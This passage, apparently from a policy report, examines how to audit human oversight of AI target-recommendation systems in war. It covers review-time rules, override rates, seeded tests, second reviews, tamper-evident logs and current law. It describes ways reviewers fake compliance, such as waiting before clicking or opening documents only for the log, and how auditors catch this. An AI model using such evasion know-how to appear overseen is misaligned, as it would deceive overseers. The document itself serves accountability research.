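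Five seconds is also far too short to review a strike on a building with people inside. In the example above, it is only enough to open the image and find the building. ARI calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition" and says commanders could require longer where there are many civilians. But the rule would rarely make a difference for a planned strike, because it measures the time that passes before the attack, not the time anyone spends reviewing it. In Gaza, hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. Even if Congress extended the rule to software that recommends targets, the 20-second checks and the approval of the Minab strike would almost certainly have complied.

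The proposal is most useful as a limit on weapon design, because it would rule out some weapons that leave a person no time to intervene. It would be a poor test of whether anyone had reviewed a target, but a ministry could easily present compliance as proof that someone had.

### Waiting before clicking

An officer can easily meet any fixed minimum time without reviewing the file. Under a 40-second rule, an officer can open a file, look away and approve it after 41 seconds. An officer can also open 20 files at once, leave for ten minutes and then approve them all, so each appears to have had a ten-minute review.

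Investigators can detect both tricks. Waiting produces a cluster of times just above the minimum, and the 20 overlapping reviews add up to 200 minutes of work in a ten-minute period. But if the software disables the button until 40 seconds have passed, every approval will meet the minimum and investigators can no longer use the times to catch anyone. A log of which documents the officer opened is harder to fake, although people can open an image without looking at it.

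Managers can also undermine the measure by using it as a speed target. Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a monthly spreadsheet that compared their output and gave a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time that its doctors took. Day and others said they understood it as a maximum. Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that exactly reproduced the productivity scores of 87 percent of the doctors:

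Productivity score = cases handled × handle time ÷ time worked

By this formula, a doctor who worked without a break and spent six minutes on each case allotted four minutes would score 67 percent. In 2020 Cigna told Day to reach 70 percent or risk losing her job. She asked her managers how they measured quality, and one replied that "we need to get your productivity up". Cigna said that it used the spreadsheet mainly to work out how many doctors it needed and that it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp refusals. It also said that Day was a disgruntled former employee.

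An army that timed reviews to catch careless officers could also use the times to rank its staff. If commanders rewarded speed, the most careful reviewers would look like the worst performers.

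## Can override rates show whether control is real?

Refusals seem to be better evidence of whether officers would reject a bad target than review times, which show only how long they had a file open. But the override rate depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on how well people check it. A rate of one in ten or one in a thousand therefore doesn't show on its own whether reviewers are thinking for themselves or only signing.

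### What goes into an override rate

A reviewer may reject a wrong recommendation, which is the purpose of the review, or a right one, which is a mistake. Call the share of recommendations that are wrong e, the catch rate c, and the share of right recommendations that reviewers reject f. The override rate, R, is then:

R = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The last term cannot be negative, so e × c cannot be larger than R. Dividing by e gives a ceiling on the catch rate:

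c ≤ R ÷ e

Suppose the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers reject 1 percent of its recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and the reviewers reject ten. Even if all ten rejections were correct, the reviewers approved 90 wrong recommendations, however long they spent on the files.

If the reviewers instead reject 10 percent of the 1,000 targets, their catch rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. They may have rejected exactly the 100 wrong targets, or they may have rejected 100 sound ones and approved every wrong one. If they picked 100 at random, they would on average stop ten wrong strikes and 90 sound ones. Even reviewers who rejected 90 percent of the targets could in principle have caught no errors, because 900 of the targets are sound.

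A milder version of this failure could plausibly happen by accident. The Israeli personnel described earlier were most reluctant to follow the software when the expected collateral damage was high. If most misidentifications occur in strikes expected to kill few civilians, such reviewers could reject many strikes and still miss most of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, a 2026 paper on supervision in general, similarly argues that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading the reasons for rejections and reviewing individual cases.

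A low override rate can show that human review is failing, but only if the machine's error rate is known. If 0.5 percent of the machine's recommendations are wrong, reviewers who reject 1 percent may be catching every error. An army that knows the error rate only roughly should use the lowest plausible value. If that is 5 percent, reviewers who reject 1 percent catch at most a fifth of the errors.

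The error rate and the override rate must also come from the same set of recommendations. The 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender should not be compared with the rejection rate for names generated at a lower threshold. A rejection should count only if the target stays off the list. If an officer refuses a name on Monday and a colleague approves it on Tuesday, the override rate goes up but the strike still happens.

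If reviewers never reject a correct target, the ceiling equals their actual catch rate. The Israeli officer B. came close to this because he rejected a target only when he heard a woman's voice. He did not say how many names he rejected, but if ten in 100 were wrong and he rejected two, his catch rate would have been 20 percent.

A search of news coverage found no published override rate for any military targeting system, though armies may keep such figures internally. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To test that claim with an override rate, Congress would also need the software's error rate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven had made targeting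 more accurate, but civilian death figures cannot replace these rates because they do not show how many errors reviewers caught.

### A falling rate

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent.

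The reviewers may have grown used to approving, as the title suggests, but the same fall would occur if the agents made half as many mistakes or if reviewers learned which objections were not worth raising. The median delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this is little help because it includes the time the code waited for someone to open it.

### Seeing the difference and saying no

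Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones from their readiness to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. The ability is called sensitivity and the readiness is called the criterion. Both come from the catch rate and the share of right recommendations rejected:

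Sensitivity = z(c) − z(f)

Criterion = −½ × [z(c) + z(f)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. A higher criterion means the reviewer needs more evidence of a problem before saying no.

In the table below, the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time. The first three reviewers have a sensitivity of about 2.1, so they are equally good at telling when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

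| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Suspicious | 95% | 32% | 38% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The moderate reviewer and the guesser have the same override rate, but the moderate reviewer catches nearly five times as many errors. The suspicious reviewer overrides almost six times as often as the lenient one but is no more perceptive.

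The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for targets amounts to this:

Required strength of evidence = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of blocking a right one ÷ cost of approving a wrong one)

The result is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the target is wrong than if it is right before the reviewer should reject the target. Suppose a commander considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as blocking a correct one. If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, the result is 1, so the reviewer should reject whenever the evidence fits a wrong target better than a right one. An ideal reviewer with the same sensitivity as in the table would then catch 86 percent of errors and override 22 percent of recommendations. If the machine's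 error rate falls to 1 percent, the result rises to 11, and the ideal reviewer would catch 47 percent of errors and override only 2 percent of recommendations.

A steep fall in overrides can therefore be the right response to a better machine. To keep catching 86 percent of wrong strikes, the reviewer would have to block about 17 sound strikes for each wrong one stopped.

Recommendations can also change how much evidence people require, without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme linked some of them. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and the shift was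 largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task were better at it but no less prone to the shift.

Word puzzles are very different from air strikes, and each participant made only 20 judgements. But if the result carried over, analysts given a recommendation would be more willing to call someone a militant, and checking their overall accuracy would not reveal the change.

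Sensitivity also depends on the information the reviewer is given. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. If the file lacks it, a suspicious reviewer will reject more targets but will still be guessing.

### Wrong bags and wrong targets

Seeded tests measure the catch rate directly. They also help show whether approval is nominal, because they reveal how the reviewer responds to different evidence.

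For decades, airports have used software that projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. The screener presses a button if anything looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the projection.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of how well this works, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly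 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

The scores overstated the screeners' performance, however. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the projected ones, probably because some projections look artificial. The average score also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. An army that reused the same wrong targets would have the same problem.

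The airport study could not separate sensitivity from the criterion, because the airport's system did not record false alarms in a usable form. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a catch rate can be by itself. In that study, five AI models checked restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, against customer reviews. The models caught 99 to 100 percent of the errors, but one of them also rejected 58 percent of the correct recommendations, and 96 percent when they came with a detailed account of how carefully they had been checked. That model would have passed any test made up only of wrong answers. A seeded test for targeting staff therefore needs sound targets too, and the staff must not know which are which.

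Somebody also has to collect the results. In 2016 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that American airports had not been sending complete projected-threat data to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. As a result, the government could make only limited use of the data to improve training.

### How many seeded targets are enough?

Reviewers who miss 5 percent of wrong targets have only a 4.6 percent chance of catching all 60 in a seeded test (0.95 to the 60th power). Catching all 60 therefore puts the miss rate below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. When reviewers miss none, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded targets, so it is nearly 15 percent for 20 targets and 1 percent for 300. A single miss in 60 raises the limit to about 8 percent.

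These limits apply only to the kinds of error in the test. Testing reviewers with sixty obvious mistakes, such as a bus identified as a tank, does not show how they would handle a school on the site of an old naval compound.

Comparing individual reviewers takes more seeded targets. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a rough ranking, and that an average of about 210 gave the reliability recommended for decisions with consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9 percent, 60 seeded targets would require about 2,070 recommendations. Giving 60 to each of 20 reviewers would require more than 41,000 recommendations, over three times the number of targets that US forces struck in the Iran campaign. A targeting cell could measure its overall catch rate during a short war, but it could hardly measure each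 officer's.

### Why not seed a live strike system?

A screener who misses a projected bomb causes no harm, but if an officer approves a seeded target, something must stop the strike. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests for bank staff who approve the actions of AI agents. The staff would receive proposals with serious errors, and the system would block any they approved before it took effect. The risk that the block fails may be acceptable for a payment.

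Even a very reliable block may not be reliable enough in a strike system. Suppose a command seeds 1,000 false targets a month, reviewers approve half of them, and the block fails once in 10,000 approvals. The test would then cause a wrong strike every 20 months on average. A false target can also escape the test if another unit copies it into a database that the block does not cover. The outdated entry for the school at Minab shows how long a wrong record can survive. Officers who know about the seeding may also dismiss a strange but genuine warning as another test.

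A command could avoid these dangers by testing its staff in exercises, on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. The staff would review real files from past operations. Most would be sound, but some would be altered to contain mistakes that have happened before, such as a militant's phone being carried by his son or a building whose use has changed. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps already measures its targeting cell's output in exercises, and adding targets known to be wrong would let it measure accuracy too.

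People may behave differently in an exercise because they know that nobody will die and that somebody is watching. Exercises should therefore match the volume and length of a real shift, and investigators should compare review times with those from operations. If officers take a minute per file in the exercise and 15 seconds in the war, the exercise result is probably too favourable. Hsu and colleagues consider it an open question whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also call for safeguards against using the results to punish staff. Officers who expect punishment for every miss can protect themselves by rejecting far too many files.

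### Reviewing a sample again

In a blind second review, another reviewer examines a random sample of past cases without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This method does not require false targets. The sample must include rejections as well as approvals, because the rejections are needed to estimate how many errors the first reviewer caught.

Suppose a cell approves 950 of 1,000 recommendations and rejects 50. Second reviewers examine 200 of the approved targets and find ten that were wrong, which suggests about 48 among all 950. They also examine all 50 rejected targets and agree that 30 were wrong. The machine therefore made about 78 errors, of which the cell caught 30, or 39 percent. With the same override rate of 5 percent, the cell could have caught up to 65 percent of the errors. Allowing for chance in the sample of 200, the true catch rate could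 be from about 26 to 57 percent.

The method works poorly when errors are rare. If the machine is wrong 3 percent of the time and the first reviewer approves everything unread, a sample of 60 approvals will contain no errors about one time in six. Someone could easily mistake an error-free sample for proof of careful checking. A seeded test would expose the same reviewer almost at once.

The second reviewer can also repeat the first one's mistake, as successive reviewers did at Minab, so that reviewer needs fresh evidence, such as a new photograph, as well as more time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote code. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would show whether something was wrong.

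### Taking the recommendation away

An army can also measure how much a recommendation sways its reviewers by hiding it from some of them. In a test with known answers, reviewers might reject 80 percent of the wrong targets without seeing the recommendation and 30 percent after seeing it. The recommendation would then have lowered the rejection rate by 50 percentage points.

Without known answers, the comparison can show that the recommendation influenced reviewers, but not whether it made their decisions worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the choice to accept or reject advice and finds that, when the AI is more accurate than the person, being generally willing to accept its advice improves results. A reviewer who changes their mind after seeing the recommendation may therefore be right to do so.

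The test is also hard to run in a targeting cell, where a file usually exists only because a person or a system has proposed a target, so its presence in the queue is already a recommendation. To hide that, the staff running the test would have to mix in files on buildings and people that nobody had proposed.

### Combining speed and catch rate

Review time and catch rate are more informative together than alone. In the table, review is fast if most approvals take less than the minimum time for the task.

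| | Low catch rate | High catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast review | Reviewers are probably approving without checking. Look for too much volume, pressure for output or excessive trust. | Staff may be skilled and the errors obvious, or the test may be too easy. Try harder errors. |
| Slow review | The file may lack the evidence needed, or reviewers may lack the skill or freedom to refuse. Some may just be waiting before they click. | This is the best evidence of real control, if the test resembles live work. |

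The table leaves out wrongful rejections, which investigators have to check in every case. Reviewers who reject nearly everything appear in the right-hand column, whether they are fast or slow.

More time is most likely to help when review is fast and the catch rate is low. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts for planted wrong figures. It caught a third of them when it looked up one figure per draft and all of them when it looked up nine. A human reviewer whose only problem is haste would probably show the same pattern.

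When reviewers take their time but still catch few wrong targets, investigators should give the same staff the same targets with better evidence and ask them privately what they think of each. If the staff now recognise the errors and reject the targets, the original evidence was inadequate. If they recognise the errors but still approve the targets, they need the freedom to refuse, which more time or better evidence won't give them.

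## What must be recorded so that human control can be audited after a strike?

Review times, override rates and second reviews all depend on records made at the time, before anyone knew which strikes would go wrong. Memory is less reliable. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, crew members told US Navy investigators that the plane had been descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing the whole time.

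An investigator can use sensor data of this kind to establish where an aircraft was. To judge whether a person controlled a strike, the investigator also needs to know what that person saw, how that person used the information, and what they had the authority to decide.

### What an investigator needs to know

The record should start with the software's recommendation and confidence score, and it must include the data that raised the score. According to Human Rights Watch, Yossi Sariel's book on military AI describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. That machine could rate someone as more suspicious for sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or merely for repeatedly changing phones or addresses, as many civilians do in a war. An investigator who finds only a score of 87 in the log cannot tell which of these produced it.

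The record should also include the software version, because the same score can mean different things in different versions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. The platform's name may not be enough to identify the model used. Claude was built into Maven, and a Pentagon official swore in a June 2026 court filing that a version of xAI's Grok had also contributed to Maven's work in the Iran campaign. If the version is recorded, auditors can check its scores against results. If the scores are meant as probabilities, about 80 of every 100 targets that scored 0.8 should turn out to have been correct.

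Officers reportedly set Lavender's threshold, so the record also needs the threshold in force, who set it and when.

The log must also keep a copy of the screen the reviewer saw, because a link to a database shows its current contents, which may have changed since the review. If staff correct an outdated entry after a strike, an investigator who follows the link will see the corrected entry and wonder how the reviewer missed it. The log should also list which documents the reviewer opened, when they opened and closed them, and what they changed or rejected. Finally, it must include the name of each person who approved a step and the limits of their authority.

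An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, proposes speaking part of this record aloud. The operator would state the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and any warning about the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item by name before authorising the strike. In the article's hypothetical scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's software, built on sixteen hours of work by analysts the commander has never met. The Australian log might hold only those last 90 seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, makes whoever runs the combined system responsible for keeping such records coherent across organisations.

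### Reading the record of one strike

The following record is of a fictional strike.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Attack building 417 as a rocket store |
| Confidence score | 0.81, based on truck movements and one intercepted call |
| Threshold | Colonel R lowered it from 0.90 to 0.80 at 06:00 that day |
| Software | Version 4.2, in use for two days |
| Earlier decision | Analyst A rejected the target at 09:15: "Trucks may be delivering flour." Captain D resubmitted it at 13:40 with no new evidence |
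| On the reviewer's screen | A summary, a satellite image 14 months old and a warning about the image's age |
| On file but not on the screen | A satellite image three days old and Analyst A's rejection |
| Reviewer's actions | Lieutenant B opened the file at 14:02:10, dismissed the warning at 14:02:14 and approved the target at 14:02:41 |
| Expected civilian deaths | Major C changed six to two at 14:20: "Night strike" |
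| Legal advice | Captain L read the damage estimate and cleared the strike at 14:40 |
| Authorisation | Colonel E, whose limit was five expected civilian deaths, authorised the strike at 15:05 |
| Outcome | The bomb hit at 22:30. The building was a bakery, and eight civilians died |

Lieutenant B dismissed a valid warning after four seconds and approved the target 27 seconds later, but an auditor who examined only B, the most obvious suspect, would miss most of what went wrong. A day earlier, a target with a score of 0.81 would not have reached B at all, so the auditor should ask Colonel R why the threshold fell. Captain D put a rejected target back in the queue without new evidence. Whoever designed the screen had it show B the old image but not the recent one or the earlier rejection.

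Major C's reason for the change may be honest, since fewer people are likely to be in a warehouse at night. But the change also brought the strike within Colonel E's limit, so the auditor should check whether C's other revisions tend to end up just below it. The lower estimate was correct only if the building was in fact a warehouse and not a bakery, because bakers often work at night. Captain L and Colonel E both relied on that identification without opening the evidence for it.

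If the unit had deleted its rejections, the record would begin at 13:40, and nobody would learn that an analyst had identified the problem that morning. A blind second review needs the rejections too. The Singapore document recommends that logs of AI agents include rejected plans. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require the Pentagon to collect cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed.

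### Clicking for the log

Staff can open every document just so the log shows it, without reading any of them, but auditors can look for patterns. If a reviewer opened the same five documents in each of 200 files, in the same order and for two seconds each, they were probably not reading them.

A unit could also require a written reason for each approval, but busy people will paste in the same sentence every time. An article in The Cove suggests five questions for the legal officer to ask before a strike. The last is what the officer would ask if given ten more seconds, which is harder to answer with a stock phrase. But in the article's scenario, the lawyer has only thirty seconds to give advice, or six seconds per question.

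Record-keeping can use up review time. If a reviewer handles 60 files an hour and spends 20 seconds typing notes on each, the notes take 20 minutes of that hour. The software should collect nearly everything automatically and prompt for a written reason only when someone rejects a target, resubmits one or dismisses a serious warning.

### Stopping later edits

After the bakery strike, several people would have a motive to delete Analyst A's rejection. A chain of hashes makes that hard to do unnoticed. A hash is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that gives the same one. In a chained log, each hash also depends on the one before:

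Hash of entry 412 = H(contents of entry 412, hash of entry 411)

If someone deletes or alters entry 412, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 413. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, perhaps within seconds, so the unit must also send its latest hash to an outside office at regular intervals. If it did so every ten minutes, the office would have had a hash covering the 09:15 rejection by 09:25, about 13 hours before the bomb fell. Removing the rejection after that would cause a mismatch with the office's hash.

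Auditors can detect an edit with the outside hash, but they would need a copy of the log to recover the original, so another command should hold a full, encrypted one. The hash chain also does not show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, or whether a strike went unlogged. To find missing entries, auditors would have to compare the log with separate records, such as those of bombs loaded and dropped.

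*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs are older than today's AI, but it studies the narrower problem of whether a record survives a crash after the software has confirmed saving it. For a planned strike, the software should store the record safely before it passes on the approval. An air defence crew cannot wait for that, so their system would have to write its log as it fires.

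*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, a developer's blog post, proposes this kind of log for targeting software and claims that no such proof of human review exists for the first day of strikes on Iran. Outsiders cannot check the claim because the Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed what Maven records.

### How long to keep it

A few months is too short a time to keep strike records. The US inquiry into the Minab strike was still unreleased more than nine months after the attack, and the error behind the strike was about a decade old. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, which is a good reason to permanently keep the records of any strike that may have killed civilians. The army should also keep a working copy of each software version, so investigators can rerun the old data and check whether they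 get the same recommendation.

Limited storage space is a weak excuse for deleting any of these records. If a campaign produced 100,000 recommendations, including rejected ones, and each record took up 200 megabytes, the total would be 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Full-length video would need far more. A better objection to keeping the records is that they contain surveillance data on many people whom reviewers cleared. An army could limit the harm by letting auditors see that data while barring its use for new targeting.

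### The moral crumple zone

A detailed log of Lieutenant B's clicks makes it easy to blame Lieutenant B. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

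One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which many people blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out when the system signaled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

A log creates a moral crumple zone if it records every action of the last few people involved but none of the decisions that shaped their work. In the fictional record, the entries about the threshold, the resubmission and the hidden image keep B from taking all the blame. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that traceability concerns designers and developers as well as operators. An army should therefore log who chose the screen layout, who accepted the test results and who set the staffing.

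Naming one responsible person does not solve the problem. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents generally, lists "human oversight nominalism" as a risk and proposes that every agent have a human owner who is accountable in substance. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would hold a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. That commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, rather than the person at the screen. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would also require, where appropriate, that the accountable people have training, access to the basis for important recommendations, and the practical ability to stop the system. Gillibrand's conditions are the better safeguard against scapegoating,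 because investigators could use the log to check whether they were met.

Elish's argument does not excuse everyone who works with a machine. A fair auditor would hold B responsible for dismissing the warning on the screen and Captain D responsible for the resubmission.

### What the rules require now

The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 require its systems to be traceable, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. On its *Responsible AI* web page, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office pledged to develop and deploy only AI that follows these principles. Directive 3000.09 also requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit the technology and data sources of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it does not cover software that only recommends targets. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, and in June Senator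 Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of the rapid update that President Trump had ordered.

A U.S. Air Force instruction on targeting requires the records of its processes to be managed under the service's general records management rules. This covers how existing records are kept, but a unit could follow such rules and still have no record of which images a reviewer opened.

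Allied rules are similarly broad. NATO's principles for military AI include traceability and call for "clear human responsibility", while a British defence directive quoted in The Cove asks for "appropriate human oversight". A US-backed political declaration says military AI should be auditable, but its guidelines are not legally binding, according to a Pentagon news item carried by the 315th Airlift Wing.

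The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says the logs are meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. Companies must generally keep logs for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

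The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Once the duties apply, police who use software to match a face will have to log who checked the match, but the Act will not require an army to keep such a record when it uses similar software to choose whom to bomb. Even where the Act applies, logs can support human oversight but do not satisfy the Act's separate requirements for it, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* notes.

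### What Congress may add

Schiff's and Kelly's bills would both require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after an attack. Schiff's requirement applies to weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets, so it is unclear whether it would cover Maven, which is not itself a weapon. Kelly's applies to any military AI capability, but would require records only "to the maximum extent practicable". Gillibrand's bill clearly covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations, and calls for logging and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review".

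None of the three bills lists the threshold, the software version or the documents a reviewer opened, and none sets a number of years for keeping the records. Just Security also found that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision or explain it to affected civilians. The Pentagon could log only the recommendation and the final click and still claim to comply.

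Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a House bill would for five years require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The record would then have to name that source and show that it was independent. Independence can be hard to show, since a transcript of an intercepted call may come from speech-recognition software.

Audit requirements are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover auditability and traceability, and to include systems that recommend or influence decisions to use force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, linked the change to the use of such systems for planning strikes in Iran. The Senate version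 would create a repository of AI failures. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill.

### Who could read the record

Armies object that these records would reveal intelligence sources and methods. DiNapoli cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whose book *The Double Black Box* examines the combination of government secrecy and AI that is hard to understand. The objection is a good reason not to publish the record of each strike, but a weak reason not to keep one. Schiff's bill would make the technology auditable by cleared Pentagon staff. The times, threshold and decisions can also go in a separate part of the record, which an auditor could read without learning who the informant was.

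A cryptographic structure called a Merkle tree lets an auditor confirm that one strike's record belongs to the log without seeing the others. For a log of a million records, this takes about 20 hashes.

| Auditor | What they could see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The whole record | It is judging its own decisions |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Most Pentagon records | The defence secretary can block some inquiries on national security grounds |
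| Congress | What the Pentagon hands over, if necessary under subpoena | Delay, and the majority's willingness to insist |
| A court | The evidence in a particular case | Someone must bring the case, and the government can claim that evidence is a state secret |

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares audit logs to aircraft black boxes. It says automatically generated reports are only an input to an audit, which also needs a defined scope, authority and independence. A strike may not get the outside investigators that an airline crash does, because the military command may be the only body that ever sees its own targeting logs.

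The inspector general is better placed, because the office can read classified files and is outside the command that ordered the strike. If the defence secretary blocks an inquiry, the law requires that Congress be told.

Congress can demand records but often works without them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's 2026 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, listed five witnesses from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but none from the Pentagon. The documents submitted for the record were public ones, including the +972 article on Lavender. Senator Gillibrand's office says she has demanded a bipartisan investigation of the Iranian school strike, including whether AI helped select the target. Kelly's bill would give the defence committees a classified briefing twice a year on trends in AI incidents. These briefings might reveal that reviewers were missing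 many errors, but members would not necessarily see the record of any particular strike.

*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) lists political resistance to accountability among the reasons human oversight fails. A court could overcome some of that resistance. A court-martial can examine classified evidence in a closed session, and prosecutors could use the log to show what an officer had on the screen. But the military decides whether to hold a court-martial. Relatives of the dead who sue in an ordinary American court may never obtain the log, because judges usually decline to review military targeting decisions.

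## What do law and military policy require of the person who approves?

Even with a complete log, an auditor needs a standard for judging what the officer did. The main one is the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to verify their targets. The Pentagon has its own directive, members of Congress want to add to it, and diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing a treaty. None of these texts sets a minimum review time, a maximum error rate or a required catch rate. They differ on whether they cover software that only recommends targets, and on whether an officer who approved a file without reading it would have complied.

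| Rule | Legal force | Covers software that only recommends? | Would an unread approval comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Binding treaty, with similar duties in customary law | Yes | No, unless others have properly verified the target |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | No | Not if "judgment" means an informed decision |
| House provision for 2027 | Not law | Yes | Depends on the policy the Pentagon writes |
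| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Not law | Yes | Probably not |
| UN expert group's draft | None | No | The approval may put the system outside the text |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | None | Yes | The state could comply by training the officer |
| Remarks after the US-China talks | None | Apparently | Yes |

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even after approval, attackers must call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

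The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but both accept that they must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds every state.

In case of doubt, other articles of the protocol require an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian and that a building such as a school is not in military use. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has similarly required officers to treat people and objects as protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An officer who has looked at none of that information has no basis of their own for overcoming the presumption, so they can approve an attack lawfully only by relying on somebody else's work.

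The law allows a commander to rely on other people's work in identifying targets, so a quick signature can be legitimate. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct the forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly.

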